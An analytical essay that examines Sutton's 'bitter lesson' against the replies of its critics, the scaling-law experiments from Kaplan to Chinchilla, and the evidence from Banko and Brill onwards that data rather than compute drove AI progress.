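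The delay between chess and Go shows how a hardware forecast can look right for the wrong reason. Go has about 250 moves per position and chess about 35, so an alpha-beta search eight half-moves deep takes about 2,600 times as much work in Go. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they need 17 years to make up the difference. A forecaster in 1997 could therefore have predicted success in 2014, or in 2022 if the search had to go twelve half-moves deep. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, close to the first date, but according to DeepMind it examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. It won by judging positions well, which the calculation leaves out.

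### Speech and vision

Sutton's example from speech recognition is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and did much more computation. By Sutton's account, the statistical methods won.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as a sequence of hidden states that produce the recorded sound. It learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and which sounds each state tends to produce. Computation made it possible to estimate these probabilities and search for the most likely sequence, but the search also needed a good algorithm. With 100 states and 100 time steps, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences. The standard method keeps only the best sequence leading to each state at each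 step, so it finds the most likely one overall in about a million comparisons.

Speech researchers still had to decide what the states represented. They commonly used parts of phonemes and linked them to words with pronunciation dictionaries written by people. The statistical systems kept some linguistic knowledge and learned their numerical parameters. Deep learning later removed more of the hand-built structure. Sutton credits its success to more computation "together with learning on huge training sets", but he gives the training sets no separate place in his general argument.

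His account of computer vision is the shortest. Early programs looked for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Sutton wrote that researchers had discarded all this, and that modern networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". But without the shared weights that convolution provides, AlexNet would have had about ten times as many parameters to learn from the same photographs. Sutton also advises against building in simple ideas about space or symmetries, and convolution is one such idea.

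*The bitter lesson six years on* recounts how Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced convolution in 2020 with the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. It achieved the best results of its time after training on more than 300 million images. Convolution was therefore dispensable in the long run, as Sutton's argument would suggest. But the Vision Transformer trained on 250 times as many images as AlexNet's contest provided, so computation alone did not replace convolution.

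### Replies to Sutton

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson* that deep learning had moved the human work elsewhere. People still designed a suitable network for most problems, chose how to train it, and put knowledge into the labels. He gave the example of a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and can recognise red under different lighting. He thought that creating enough labelled images to teach a network this would build in knowledge as much as programming it directly would.

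Sutton has a good answer about network design. A learning method that works on many problems, and improves as computers do, differs from a rule about rooks, even if both took ingenuity to invent. His essay asks researchers to build in methods of discovery rather than the discoveries themselves. This answer works less well for labels, which record human judgements about a particular subject. Training without labels doesn't fully solve the problem. *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021), which is sympathetic to Sutton, concedes that researchers need considerable insight, often specific to the domain, to design tasks that teach a network useful things without labels.

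Brooks also objected to the resources required. According to some computer architects, he said, the doubling time for computation on a single chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. He compared the 2,500 watts used by a self-driving car's computers with the 20 watts used by the brain, and argued that researchers should judge a method by all the resources it uses, including human effort and energy.

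Sutton can reply that his argument only needs computation to get cheaper, whatever the source. Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips now doubles about every 21 months, so Brooks's warning about hardware has not held up, at least for AI chips. However, Sutton called falling cost the "ultimate reason" for the lesson, and it explains only about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2012. Higher spending explains the rest. Brooks is also still right that a robot with a small battery may need a specialised method today, whichever methods work best in the long run.

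Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam also responded to Sutton, in April 2019. TWIML AI's *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI* covers his work on specialised convolutional networks and his views on the relative importance of models, data and compute. The statistical case for building in structure is that a model that assumes little can fit many patterns, so it needs many examples to rule out the wrong ones, and correct assumptions rule some of them out in advance. The assumptions stop helping once there is enough data, and any false ones do harm, but when data is scarce they can determine whether learning works at all. For example, a hospital with records of only 1,000 patients can't make up for the missing data by running a thousand times as many calculations.

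Sutton could answer that a system can collect its own data by acting and observing the results, as AlphaZero did. This is convincing where trials are cheap or a simulator is accurate. According to a post in ICLR Blogposts, games supply such data free and in uniform quality, while somebody has to write every text that a language model learns from. The post also warns that a company training a customer-service chatbot through experience would expose its customers to the chatbot's errors.

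Physics provides harder cases for Sutton. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who said that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of simulating subatomic particles, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers build in the symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed, and suggested that the lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) says it is still an open question whether the lesson applies to models that predict the forces between atoms. Sutton could reply that larger models will learn the symmetries themselves. But built-in knowledge holds a program back when it is wrong or incomplete. An exact symmetry is neither, so there is less reason to expect progress to level off, as it usually does with built-in knowledge.

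Nielsen's main complaint was that "ultimately" could mean 5 years or 100, which is little help to someone choosing a method now. He also named computing problems where human understanding still works better. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as an operating system or a pocket calculator, and better algorithms for factoring large whole numbers have contributed far more than Moore's law. Nielsen anticipated the reply that Sutton's essay is about AI, and objected that this amounts to defining AI as the problems that hand-designed methods handle badly, which would make the lesson nearly true by definition.

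The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had a different reason for thinking the examples too narrow. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he noted that games, object classification and speech recognition are closed-ended, while common sense is open-ended. He showed that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, failed simple questions such as where someone's clothes were after the person had left them somewhere. Later language models became far better at open-ended questions, which would strongly support Sutton if these models are an example of his lesson, though Marcus doubts that they are.

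### Sutton on language models in 2025

In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that language models use massive computation and improve with more of it, up to the limits of the text on the internet, but that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and said that this would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

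Sutton's objection goes beyond the supply of text. A reinforcement-learning system can learn from its rewards whether an action was good. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, and has no comparable way to discover during ordinary use what it should have said. Patel answered that models do predict the next word and adjust to errors in training. Sutton replied that this happens only in a special training phase, on data that would not be available in normal life.

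Patel then suggested a compromise in which a language model provides the starting point and learning from experience builds on it. Sutton agreed that this approach wasn't bad in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly. He speculated that this was because researchers became attached to it. The record is less uniform than he suggested. Deep Blue's designers started with human knowledge and won, and by Branwen's account reinforcement learning recovered by starting from models already trained on existing data. Patel's example was a language model trained further by reinforcement learning that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a system can calculate the consequences of assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

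Sutton also conceded a point that supports Brooks. He said that the usual training algorithm finds a solution to the problems it has seen, but that nothing in it favours solutions that generalise well to new ones. He credited good generalisation to researchers who had tried different designs until one worked. If he is right, human ingenuity remains a large part of deep learning's success, even where the network contains little knowledge of its subject.

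### What the cases can support

Sutton introduced his four cases as prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson late, so he selected them by their outcome. Even if general methods had won only half of twenty such contests, he would have had ten to choose from. A fair count would include failures of large-scale computation. Candidates include the fifth-generation project that Duch cited against Moravec, the reinforcement-learning projects that Branwen said had fizzled out, and Llama 4 Behemoth, which did not clearly beat smaller rivals. Sutton could dispute any of these, for instance by saying the fifth-generation machines reasoned from rules people had written, but he would then be deciding what counts as a general method after seeing it fail.

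The four cases also overlap, so they are closer to two independent observations than to four. Chess and Go are both board games with exact rules and a clear winner. Researchers in speech recognition and computer vision turned to deep learning within a few years of each other, using similar networks and the same kind of hardware.

The boundary between a general method and human knowledge is flexible enough to change the verdict on most of the cases:

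| Ingredient | Why it could count as general | Why it could count as human knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | works on images, sound and other data arranged in a grid | assumes that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears |
| Rules of Go, used as a simulator | self-play works with the rules of many other games | people supplied an exact description of the domain |
| Hidden Markov models | the same algorithms work on other kinds of sequence | designers chose states that represented speech sounds |
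| Text used to train a language model | the same training works on any text | people wrote it, and developers selected it |

ICLR Blogposts calls the last row a loophole because Sutton's essay warns against relying on researchers' own knowledge of a subject but does not mention knowledge that reaches a system through its training data. The post likens developers who select training text to improve particular test scores to earlier programmers who wrote hundreds of rules by hand. Both use human knowledge of the task, but they are not equivalent, since a model learns many patterns that nobody selected.

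This boundary is so flexible that language models could confirm the lesson whatever happens to them. If they keep improving, supporters can credit computation, and if another method replaces them, Sutton can say that human knowledge lost again. His prediction about learning from experience would be a better test than the four histories if someone decided beforehand how much human text a system could use and still count as learning that way. In 2025 Sutton called the lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

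## Experiments that vary scale and hold the method fixed

In each of Sutton's four histories, the method and the amount of computing changed together. An experiment can keep them apart. A researcher takes one kind of model, trains it at many sizes or on many amounts of data, and plots the error. If nothing else of importance changed, scale explains the fall in error. Several laboratories ran such experiments from 2017 onwards and found that the error usually follows a power law,

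error = a × m^(−b),

where m is the amount of data (or the number of parameters, or the training compute), a is a constant and b is an exponent that sets how quickly the error falls. Each doubling of m multiplies the error by the same factor, 2^(−b). On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and a steeper line means a larger b. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law.

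### Different slopes in different fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested leading models of the time in four fields for *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), using about 50 years of GPU time. They divided each training set into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the one before, with the largest 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They held the network's design fixed, but for each subset they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error and often retuned the training settings.

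The table gives their exponents. The last column follows from the exponents by arithmetic and assumes that the power law continues.

| Task | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 39,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | about 10 times |
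| Classifying ImageNet photographs (top-1 error) | 0.309 | about 9 times |

The tasks use different measures of error, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the exponents vary enormously. Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why the measured ones were so much smaller. This is a problem for a compute-based forecast, because a hardware trend shows only how fast m can grow. The rate of improvement also depends on b, which researchers have to measure separately for each task.

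Better methods lowered the whole line without making it steeper. For character prediction, switching to Adam, a newer algorithm for adjusting the weights, reduced the error by about 5%. The line for that task is so flat that the same reduction would otherwise take about 1.7 times as much data. In image classification, where the line is steep, a 5% reduction would take only about 1.2 times as much data. A modest improvement in method can therefore replace a lot of extra data on tasks where adding data reduces error slowly.

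The power law did not hold for very small datasets. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image classifiers did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues also expected the error to level off above zero with enough data, partly because some test labels are wrong, but none of their real tasks had reached that point.

### Kaplan's laws for language models

OpenAI ran the best-known experiments of this kind on transformers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

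Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found a power law for each of three quantities, provided the other two were not holding the model back:

- parameters, with an exponent of 0.076
- training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095
- training compute, if divided optimally, with an exponent of 0.050

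Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and ten times as much compute lowers it by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^(1/0.050)). The loss also fell on books and Wikipedia, which the models had not trained on, in parallel with the loss on the kind of text they had trained on.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that scale mattered much more than the shape of the network. One model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of a model with 48 narrower ones, but at an exponent of 0.050, making up a 3% difference takes about 1.8 times as much compute. They also thoroughly tested only one family of designs, transformers. They trained some LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence and carries a memory forward. The LSTMs matched the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

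The 2020 formula from Kaplan and colleagues predicts that loss falls toward zero as compute grows. They knew that it must eventually fail, because no model can predict text perfectly. Under their rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, the data grows so slowly that the predicted loss eventually drops below what that much data allows. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way. Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is nearly 600 times that, so applying the formula to the largest models means using it far beyond the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to break down.

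### How to divide the compute

For a transformer there is a simple approximation for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the same count as for AlexNet: two operations per parameter for each token, times 3 to include the backward pass. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it used about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

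A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that both should grow roughly as C^0.5. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In the most direct of their three analyses, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss.

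Suppose a developer has 100 times as much compute as before. Under Hoffmann's rule,

100^0.5 = 10,

so the next model should have 10 times as many parameters and train on 10 times as many tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens would become one with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens. Under Kaplan's rule, the same increase would go into about 29 times as many parameters and only 3.5 times as many tokens.

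Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss itself:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little training text. The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, which one of Hoffmann's co-authors confirmed. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected ones imply about 20, in line with Hoffmann's other two analyses. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

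With these values, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss in the example from 2.53 to 2.13, and another would lower it to about 1.95. Each increase removes a little over half of the loss remaining above the floor, so the reduction shrinks from 0.40 to 0.18.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule at a larger scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would have expected no improvement. However, the two models also differed in small ways, including the algorithm that adjusted their weights, and this was the only comparison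 at that scale.

### Why Kaplan's rule was different

The disagreement had practical consequences for the amount of training data. Most of the large models that followed GPT-3 were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann estimated that a model as large as GPT-3 should have been trained on about 3.7 trillion.

Hoffmann and colleagues argued that Kaplan's team had underestimated how well models do when trained on fewer tokens. They blamed the learning-rate schedule, which determines how the adjustments to the weights shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used a schedule meant for about 130 billion tokens and had treated the losses partway through as the results of shorter runs. A model stopped early on a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule matches the length of its run.

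Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found a different main cause. Kaplan's team had left the embedding parameters, a table that converts each token into numbers, out of its parameter counts. The table is a tiny share of a model with billions of parameters, but it makes up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters, and many of Kaplan's models were that small or smaller. When Pearce and Song applied Hoffmann's formula to models of Kaplan's sizes and counted parameters in Kaplan's way, the exponent for model size was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the table. Replacing Kaplan's type of schedule with Hoffmann's raised the exponent only from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation requires it to fall.

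Their case about parameter counting is convincing, but their models had fewer than 5 million parameters, which is very small for judging the effect of a schedule. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports reproducing one of Kaplan's curves by copying the batch size, schedule and parameter count together. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still attributes the difference to Kaplan's use of early training results.

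For a forecaster, the error itself matters more than its cause. Kaplan's curves were smooth over many orders of magnitude, yet they led developers to spend large budgets badly. A scaling law describes how the results of a particular training method change with more compute, and a better method may do more with the same amount.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

GPT-3 tested Kaplan's law outside the range it was fitted on. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute with only small deviations. Branwen had expected the curve to bend before 100 billion parameters. It did not, so he thought models with trillions of parameters would be possible and useful.

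This was a successful prediction about loss, but the curves did not predict the ability that made GPT-3 famous. It could often do a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, after seeing a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights. Branwen's explanation was that a model trained on enough varied text can't memorise every sum or puzzle in it, so at some point the most compact way to predict the text is to learn the general procedure. If so, more scale should bring more such abilities. This reasoning turned a curve for prediction error into the scaling hypothesis and led Branwen to find Moravec's dates credible.

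A blogger who signs as nost set out the missing steps in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). The argument needs four claims:

1. More compute and data will keep lowering the loss.
2. The loss could fall all the way to the irreducible level.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have a large share of all human abilities.
4. The abilities will arrive quickly enough, as the loss falls, for affordable increases in scale to matter.

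Scaling experiments directly support only the first claim. Nost accepted the first three but doubted the fourth, because the most valuable abilities might appear only when loss is very close to its floor, where each further improvement takes a huge amount of compute. The main evidence for the fourth claim was that GPT-3 seemed much more capable than GPT-2. But nost pointed out that on most of the standard language tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that developers had trained further on each task. A larger model may also be better at guessing which task a person wants done, in which case its higher score would exaggerate how much better it had become at the task itself.

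Part of this objection now looks weaker. Nost predicted that larger models would produce text that sounded more like abstract reasoning, but that little would come of it. The post already carried a note withdrawing full support for some of its claims. The gold-medal mathematics model that Patel mentioned to Sutton counts against the prediction, but that model had further training with reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show what lower prediction loss alone would have achieved.

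A small change in loss can apparently go with a large change in what a model can do. Under the corrected formula, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 and Gopher's is 2.00, a difference of just over 1%, but their MMLU scores differed by 7.6 points. The formula can't predict that gap in scores. Hoffmann and colleagues cite predictions by 73 forecasters, who expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla passed it. Forecasts of human-level AI are about abilities, so even a perfect scaling law for loss would leave out the most important step, which is predicting ability from loss.

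The experiments also don't show where the method came from. For language, Hestness and colleagues studied mainly LSTMs in 2017, the year the transformer appeared. A curve fitted to LSTMs could not have shown that a better design was about to replace them. The researchers described advances in network design as depending on "unreliable epiphany" and recommended growing datasets and computation partly because these were easier to control.

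Extrapolation has a mixed record as well. The GPT-3 curve held, but *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on Gopher, reports a roughly straight line for models from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters and a clear departure from it at 280 billion. The paper gives two possible explanations, that Gopher was trained on too little text or that the scaling law fails at that size. Chinchilla's success a few months later makes the first more likely. A bend in the curve looks the same whether scale has stopped working or somebody has made a correctable mistake.

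### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 people argued less about whether the curves were real and more about whether following them was still the best use of money and effort. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's builders, spoke of a return to an age of research, and the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker emphasised the limits of scaling. Branwen had taken the other side in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 sequel to his essay. He wrote that "the curves have not bent" and credited the field's progress almost entirely to hardware and better use of it. Notes he added in 2025 are more mixed. He had predicted that the largest vision models would resist images designed to fool them, but he now marked this as unproven, partly because researchers had turned to small models. He still thought the evidence supported his prediction that large models would be able to keep learning after their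 initial training, though nobody was using this in practice.

The basic result has held up. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with several fixed compute budgets, like Hoffmann's, in which ordinary language models again followed approximate power laws. This supports defenders of scaling against the claim that the laws were an accident of early models, but it doesn't show that the next increase in scale is worth its price.

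Hoffmann's corrected formula can be used to roughly estimate the effect of more compute. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's, with 20 tokens per parameter, ten times more compute would lower the loss by about 0.016, or less than 1%. A sceptic can argue that this is a small gain for so much compute, but a defender can answer that the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was only 0.026, and Chinchilla did clearly better on nearly every test.

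Neither should put much weight on the number, because the run is almost 900 times the size of Chinchilla's and models trained on different text have different floors. The formula predicts a loss only about 0.05 above the floor, and Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 for the floor, so the data are too imprecise to show how much room for improvement remains. The calculation also assumes about 40 trillion tokens of suitable text, and the supply is limited.

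Developers have another reason to depart from the curve. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, compared with 6N for training, so once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens for its users as it trained on, running it has used more compute than training it did. A smaller model uses less compute every time it runs. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss with a fixed amount of training compute, and that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text. A pause in the growth of model size is therefore poor evidence that scaling has failed.

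The scaling laws of 2017 to 2022 relate the size of a model's initial training to its prediction error. They don't cover reinforcement learning or computation at answer time, so the growth of these two is harder to interpret. A reasoning model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens before answering, a hundred times as much as for an answer of 1,000 tokens, but its training compute is the same in both cases.

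These techniques seem to have mattered, since the best scores on Epoch AI's index rose faster after reasoning models appeared, although the growth of training compute did not speed up to match. People who expect a return to research can say that new ideas produced the faster progress while larger initial training runs were producing smaller gains. Defenders of scaling can reply that the new ideas mattered because they gave developers more ways to turn compute into ability. Both descriptions fit, since the techniques were new and developers also used rapidly growing amounts of compute on them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to repeat Kaplan's design for reasoning models, varying the compute used for reinforcement learning while keeping the method fixed, and then do the same for computation at answer time.

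## Evidence that data drove the progress

DeepMind's Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same training compute after training on almost five times as much text. Results like this suggest a rival to the compute-centred explanation, in which AI advanced when large datasets became available and faster computers mattered mainly because they let researchers use them. A forecaster who accepts this explanation should track the supply of data, because the price of compute can be used to date future advances only if data grows along with compute.

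### A billion words and a grammar checker

The view that data drives progress is older than the deep learning revival. Around 2000, language researchers usually compared their methods on a million words of text or less. Banko and Brill tested whether those comparisons would hold with more text in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). They worked at Microsoft Research and wanted to improve a grammar checker, so they had to choose between developing better algorithms and collecting more text.

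Banko and Brill's task was to choose the right word from a set that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than", using the words around the gap. Nobody had to label examples by hand, because any well-edited text already contains the right answer. They collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this task. They trained four methods on larger and larger portions and tested them on a million words from the Wall Street Journal. The simplest method counted which word had appeared most often between the same two neighbours. The other three used a wider stretch of text. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training words, and was still rising at a billion.

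The ranking of the methods also changed with more data. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill reported that the simple counting method was among the best with a million words and the worst with a billion. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million. They suggested that the field might do better to collect more text than to keep comparing algorithms on small collections.

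The result is stronger evidence that data mattered than that methods did not. Having twenty times as much text mattered more than the choice of algorithm, but the counting method fell to last place because other methods made better use of the extra text. Banko and Brill also examined the errors that one of the better methods still made after a billion words. Of these, 57% involved rare contexts, and more text might have fixed them. More text would not have helped with another 42%, because the features the program used did not contain the answer.

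James Curran and Miles Osborne of the University of Edinburgh replied a year later in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, which measured how often individual words occurred in 1.145 billion words of news. The estimates for most very common words were within about 10% of their final values after only 5 million words. The estimate for "tightness" had still not settled after nearly a billion words, although the word occurred 2,652 times, because such words come in bursts. More text can't fix this for a model that assumes a word is equally likely everywhere. Curran and Osborne concluded that large collections require more work on models.

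Their test was severe because they joined three news collections end to end without shuffling them, so some of the drift may reflect the change of source. Unlike Banko and Brill, who had measured success at a task, they measured word frequencies. But as a remedy they proposed making a word's probability depend on its context, which modern language models do on a much larger scale.

### Simple models with a lot of data

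In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), the Google researchers Halevy, Norvig and Pereira turned findings of this kind into general advice, writing that "simple models and a lot of data trump more elaborate models" built on less data. They pointed out that speech recognition and translation had been the biggest successes in language processing, although both are harder than sorting documents by topic. They attributed this to the fact that people transcribe speech and translate documents every day for their own purposes, which leaves a large record of inputs and correct outputs. Tasks like marking the grammatical structure of sentences leave no such record, so researchers have to pay experts to create one.

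Translation programs of the time consisted mostly of huge tables of memorised phrases. Their designers added general rules, such as those for dates, only where the rules did better than memorisation. Halevy and colleagues also thought many tasks had a threshold in the amount of data needed for good results. They described a program by James Hays and Alexei Efros that removed an unwanted object from a photograph and filled the hole with a piece of another photograph. The same algorithm worked poorly with thousands of photographs to choose from and quite well with millions.

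This is good evidence that data can be the missing ingredient. The broader claim is harder to test, because comparing a simple model trained on much data with an elaborate one trained on little changes both the model and the amount of data. The essay's record as a prediction is also mixed. Halevy and colleagues told researchers to learn from unlabelled data because there was so much more of it, which is how developers later trained language models. But they also advised against replacing words with learned abstract representations and against summarising the data with a fixed set of parameters, and deep networks do both. Like Moravec, they correctly identified a resource that would matter but expected a different method to use it.

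### Three hundred million photographs

Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues tested the claim on deep networks in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017). They observed that graphics cards had become faster and networks deeper since 2012, while the largest dataset in common use still had about a million images. Google had an internal collection of 300 million images, with 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels using web text, links and user feedback, and about 20% were wrong.

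The team trained a 101-layer network on the whole collection and on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. They then trained each version further on standard tasks, including locating every object in a photograph. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images. Larger networks also benefited more. Compared with training on ImageNet, the full collection raised the object-location score by 3 points for a 152-layer network and by 1.87 points for a 50-layer one. Sun and colleagues thought this might explain why an earlier study, which used smaller networks, had seen little benefit from 100 million images.

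But every network went through its images four times, so ten times as many images also meant ten times as much computation. The paper contains enough numbers for a rough separation. With all 300 million images, the object-location score was 35.0 after 12 million training steps, 36.1 after 24 million and 36.8 after 36 million, or about 1.1 points for each doubling of computation. The network trained on 30 million images scored 31.9. At 32 images per step, its four passes took about 3.75 million steps. If the trend also holds for shorter runs, a network trained on the full collection for the same number of steps would have scored

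35.0 − 1.1 × log₂(12 / 3.75) ≈ 33.2.

The difference in images would then account for only 1.3 of the 4.9 points between the two networks, and the longer training for the other 3.6. This estimate extrapolates a trend from three measurements, but progress is usually faster early in training, which would make the share due to data even smaller.

The larger dataset was still useful, because a network eventually stops improving when it keeps seeing the same images, and a larger collection postpones that point. On ImageNet's 1.2 million images, the score rose from 22.2 after three passes to 34.5 after 150, by which time training had converged. Training on the full Google collection reached 36.8 after about seven times as many steps, and the score was still rising. Much of the value of the extra data therefore came from letting additional computation keep improving the network.

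### What ImageNet made possible

The release of ImageNet resembles a natural experiment, in which events change one factor much as an experimenter would. ImageNet was a far larger set of labelled photographs than earlier ones, and a neural network won the contest based on it two years later. Judging the dataset's effect requires knowing how well the network would have done without it.

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) describes a partial test in which AlexNet's design was retrained on smaller portions of the contest images. With one image for each of the 1,000 categories, the network's first guess was right 3.8% of the time, and with two images 4.4%. With 5 to 100 images per category, it did no better than chance, or 0.1%. Training on these larger sets had failed to converge. Since they held more information than the smaller sets, other settings might have given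 better results. The test suggests that AlexNet, trained in the usual way, needed far more than 100,000 images. It doesn't show whether another network could have managed with fewer, and researchers have continued to work on that question. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) describes contests that give entrants only 50 training images per category.

The Lugano laboratory's networks had shown an advantage on small datasets before 2012, but this persuaded few people to switch. One reason for doubt was that success on one early dataset often did not carry over to others. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) cites work by Antonio Torralba and Efros finding that classifiers trained on many of the early datasets could recognise almost nothing in images from another. ImageNet may therefore have mattered partly because other researchers trusted it as a test.

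Larger datasets helped some methods more than others. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Need More Training Data?*, studied older programs that find objects by comparing an image with templates. Performance levelled off at around ten templates and 100 examples per template. A version that built new templates out of shared parts did significantly better with the same image features, so the researchers expected the largest gains to come from better representations and algorithms that could use large datasets. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015), however, reports that one older detector kept improving with more images, though it remained less accurate overall, while another gained only modestly.

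AlexNet and the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest trained on the same images, so data alone can't explain the gap between their scores. But a large dataset could have created the gap by helping AlexNet more than the runner-up's method. If so, the gap can't be divided into a part due to the data and a part due to the network.

The years after 2012 are a better test of whether data was the main driver, because the contest's training set stayed the same. A single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2%, and the 101-layer network that Sun and colleagues trained on the same 1.2 million images had 6.1%. Training that network first on the 300 million Google images lowered its error to 5.3%. On this test, deeper networks and more computation removed two thirds of the error with no new photographs, and 250 times as many photographs then removed about an eighth of what was left. The comparison favours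 the networks, because they had removed the easiest errors before the extra images were added, but data alone still can't explain the first improvement.

### Do breakthroughs follow datasets?

In *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 essay for Edge, Alexander Wissner-Gross based his argument on timing, comparing the age of the main algorithm with the age of the main dataset for each of six famous advances.

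| Advance | Algorithm and its age | Dataset and its age |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | hidden Markov model, 10 years | recordings of Wall Street Journal articles and other texts, 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov, 1997 | NegaScout search, 14 years | 700,000 grandmaster games, 6 years |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | statistical translation, 17 years | 1.8 trillion tokens of web and news text, under 1 year |
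| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | mixture of experts, 20 years | 8.6 million documents, 1 year |
| GoogLeNet classifies ImageNet photographs, 2014 | convolutional network, 25 years | ImageNet, 4 years |
| DeepMind's program plays 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 23 years | Arcade Learning Environment, 2 years |

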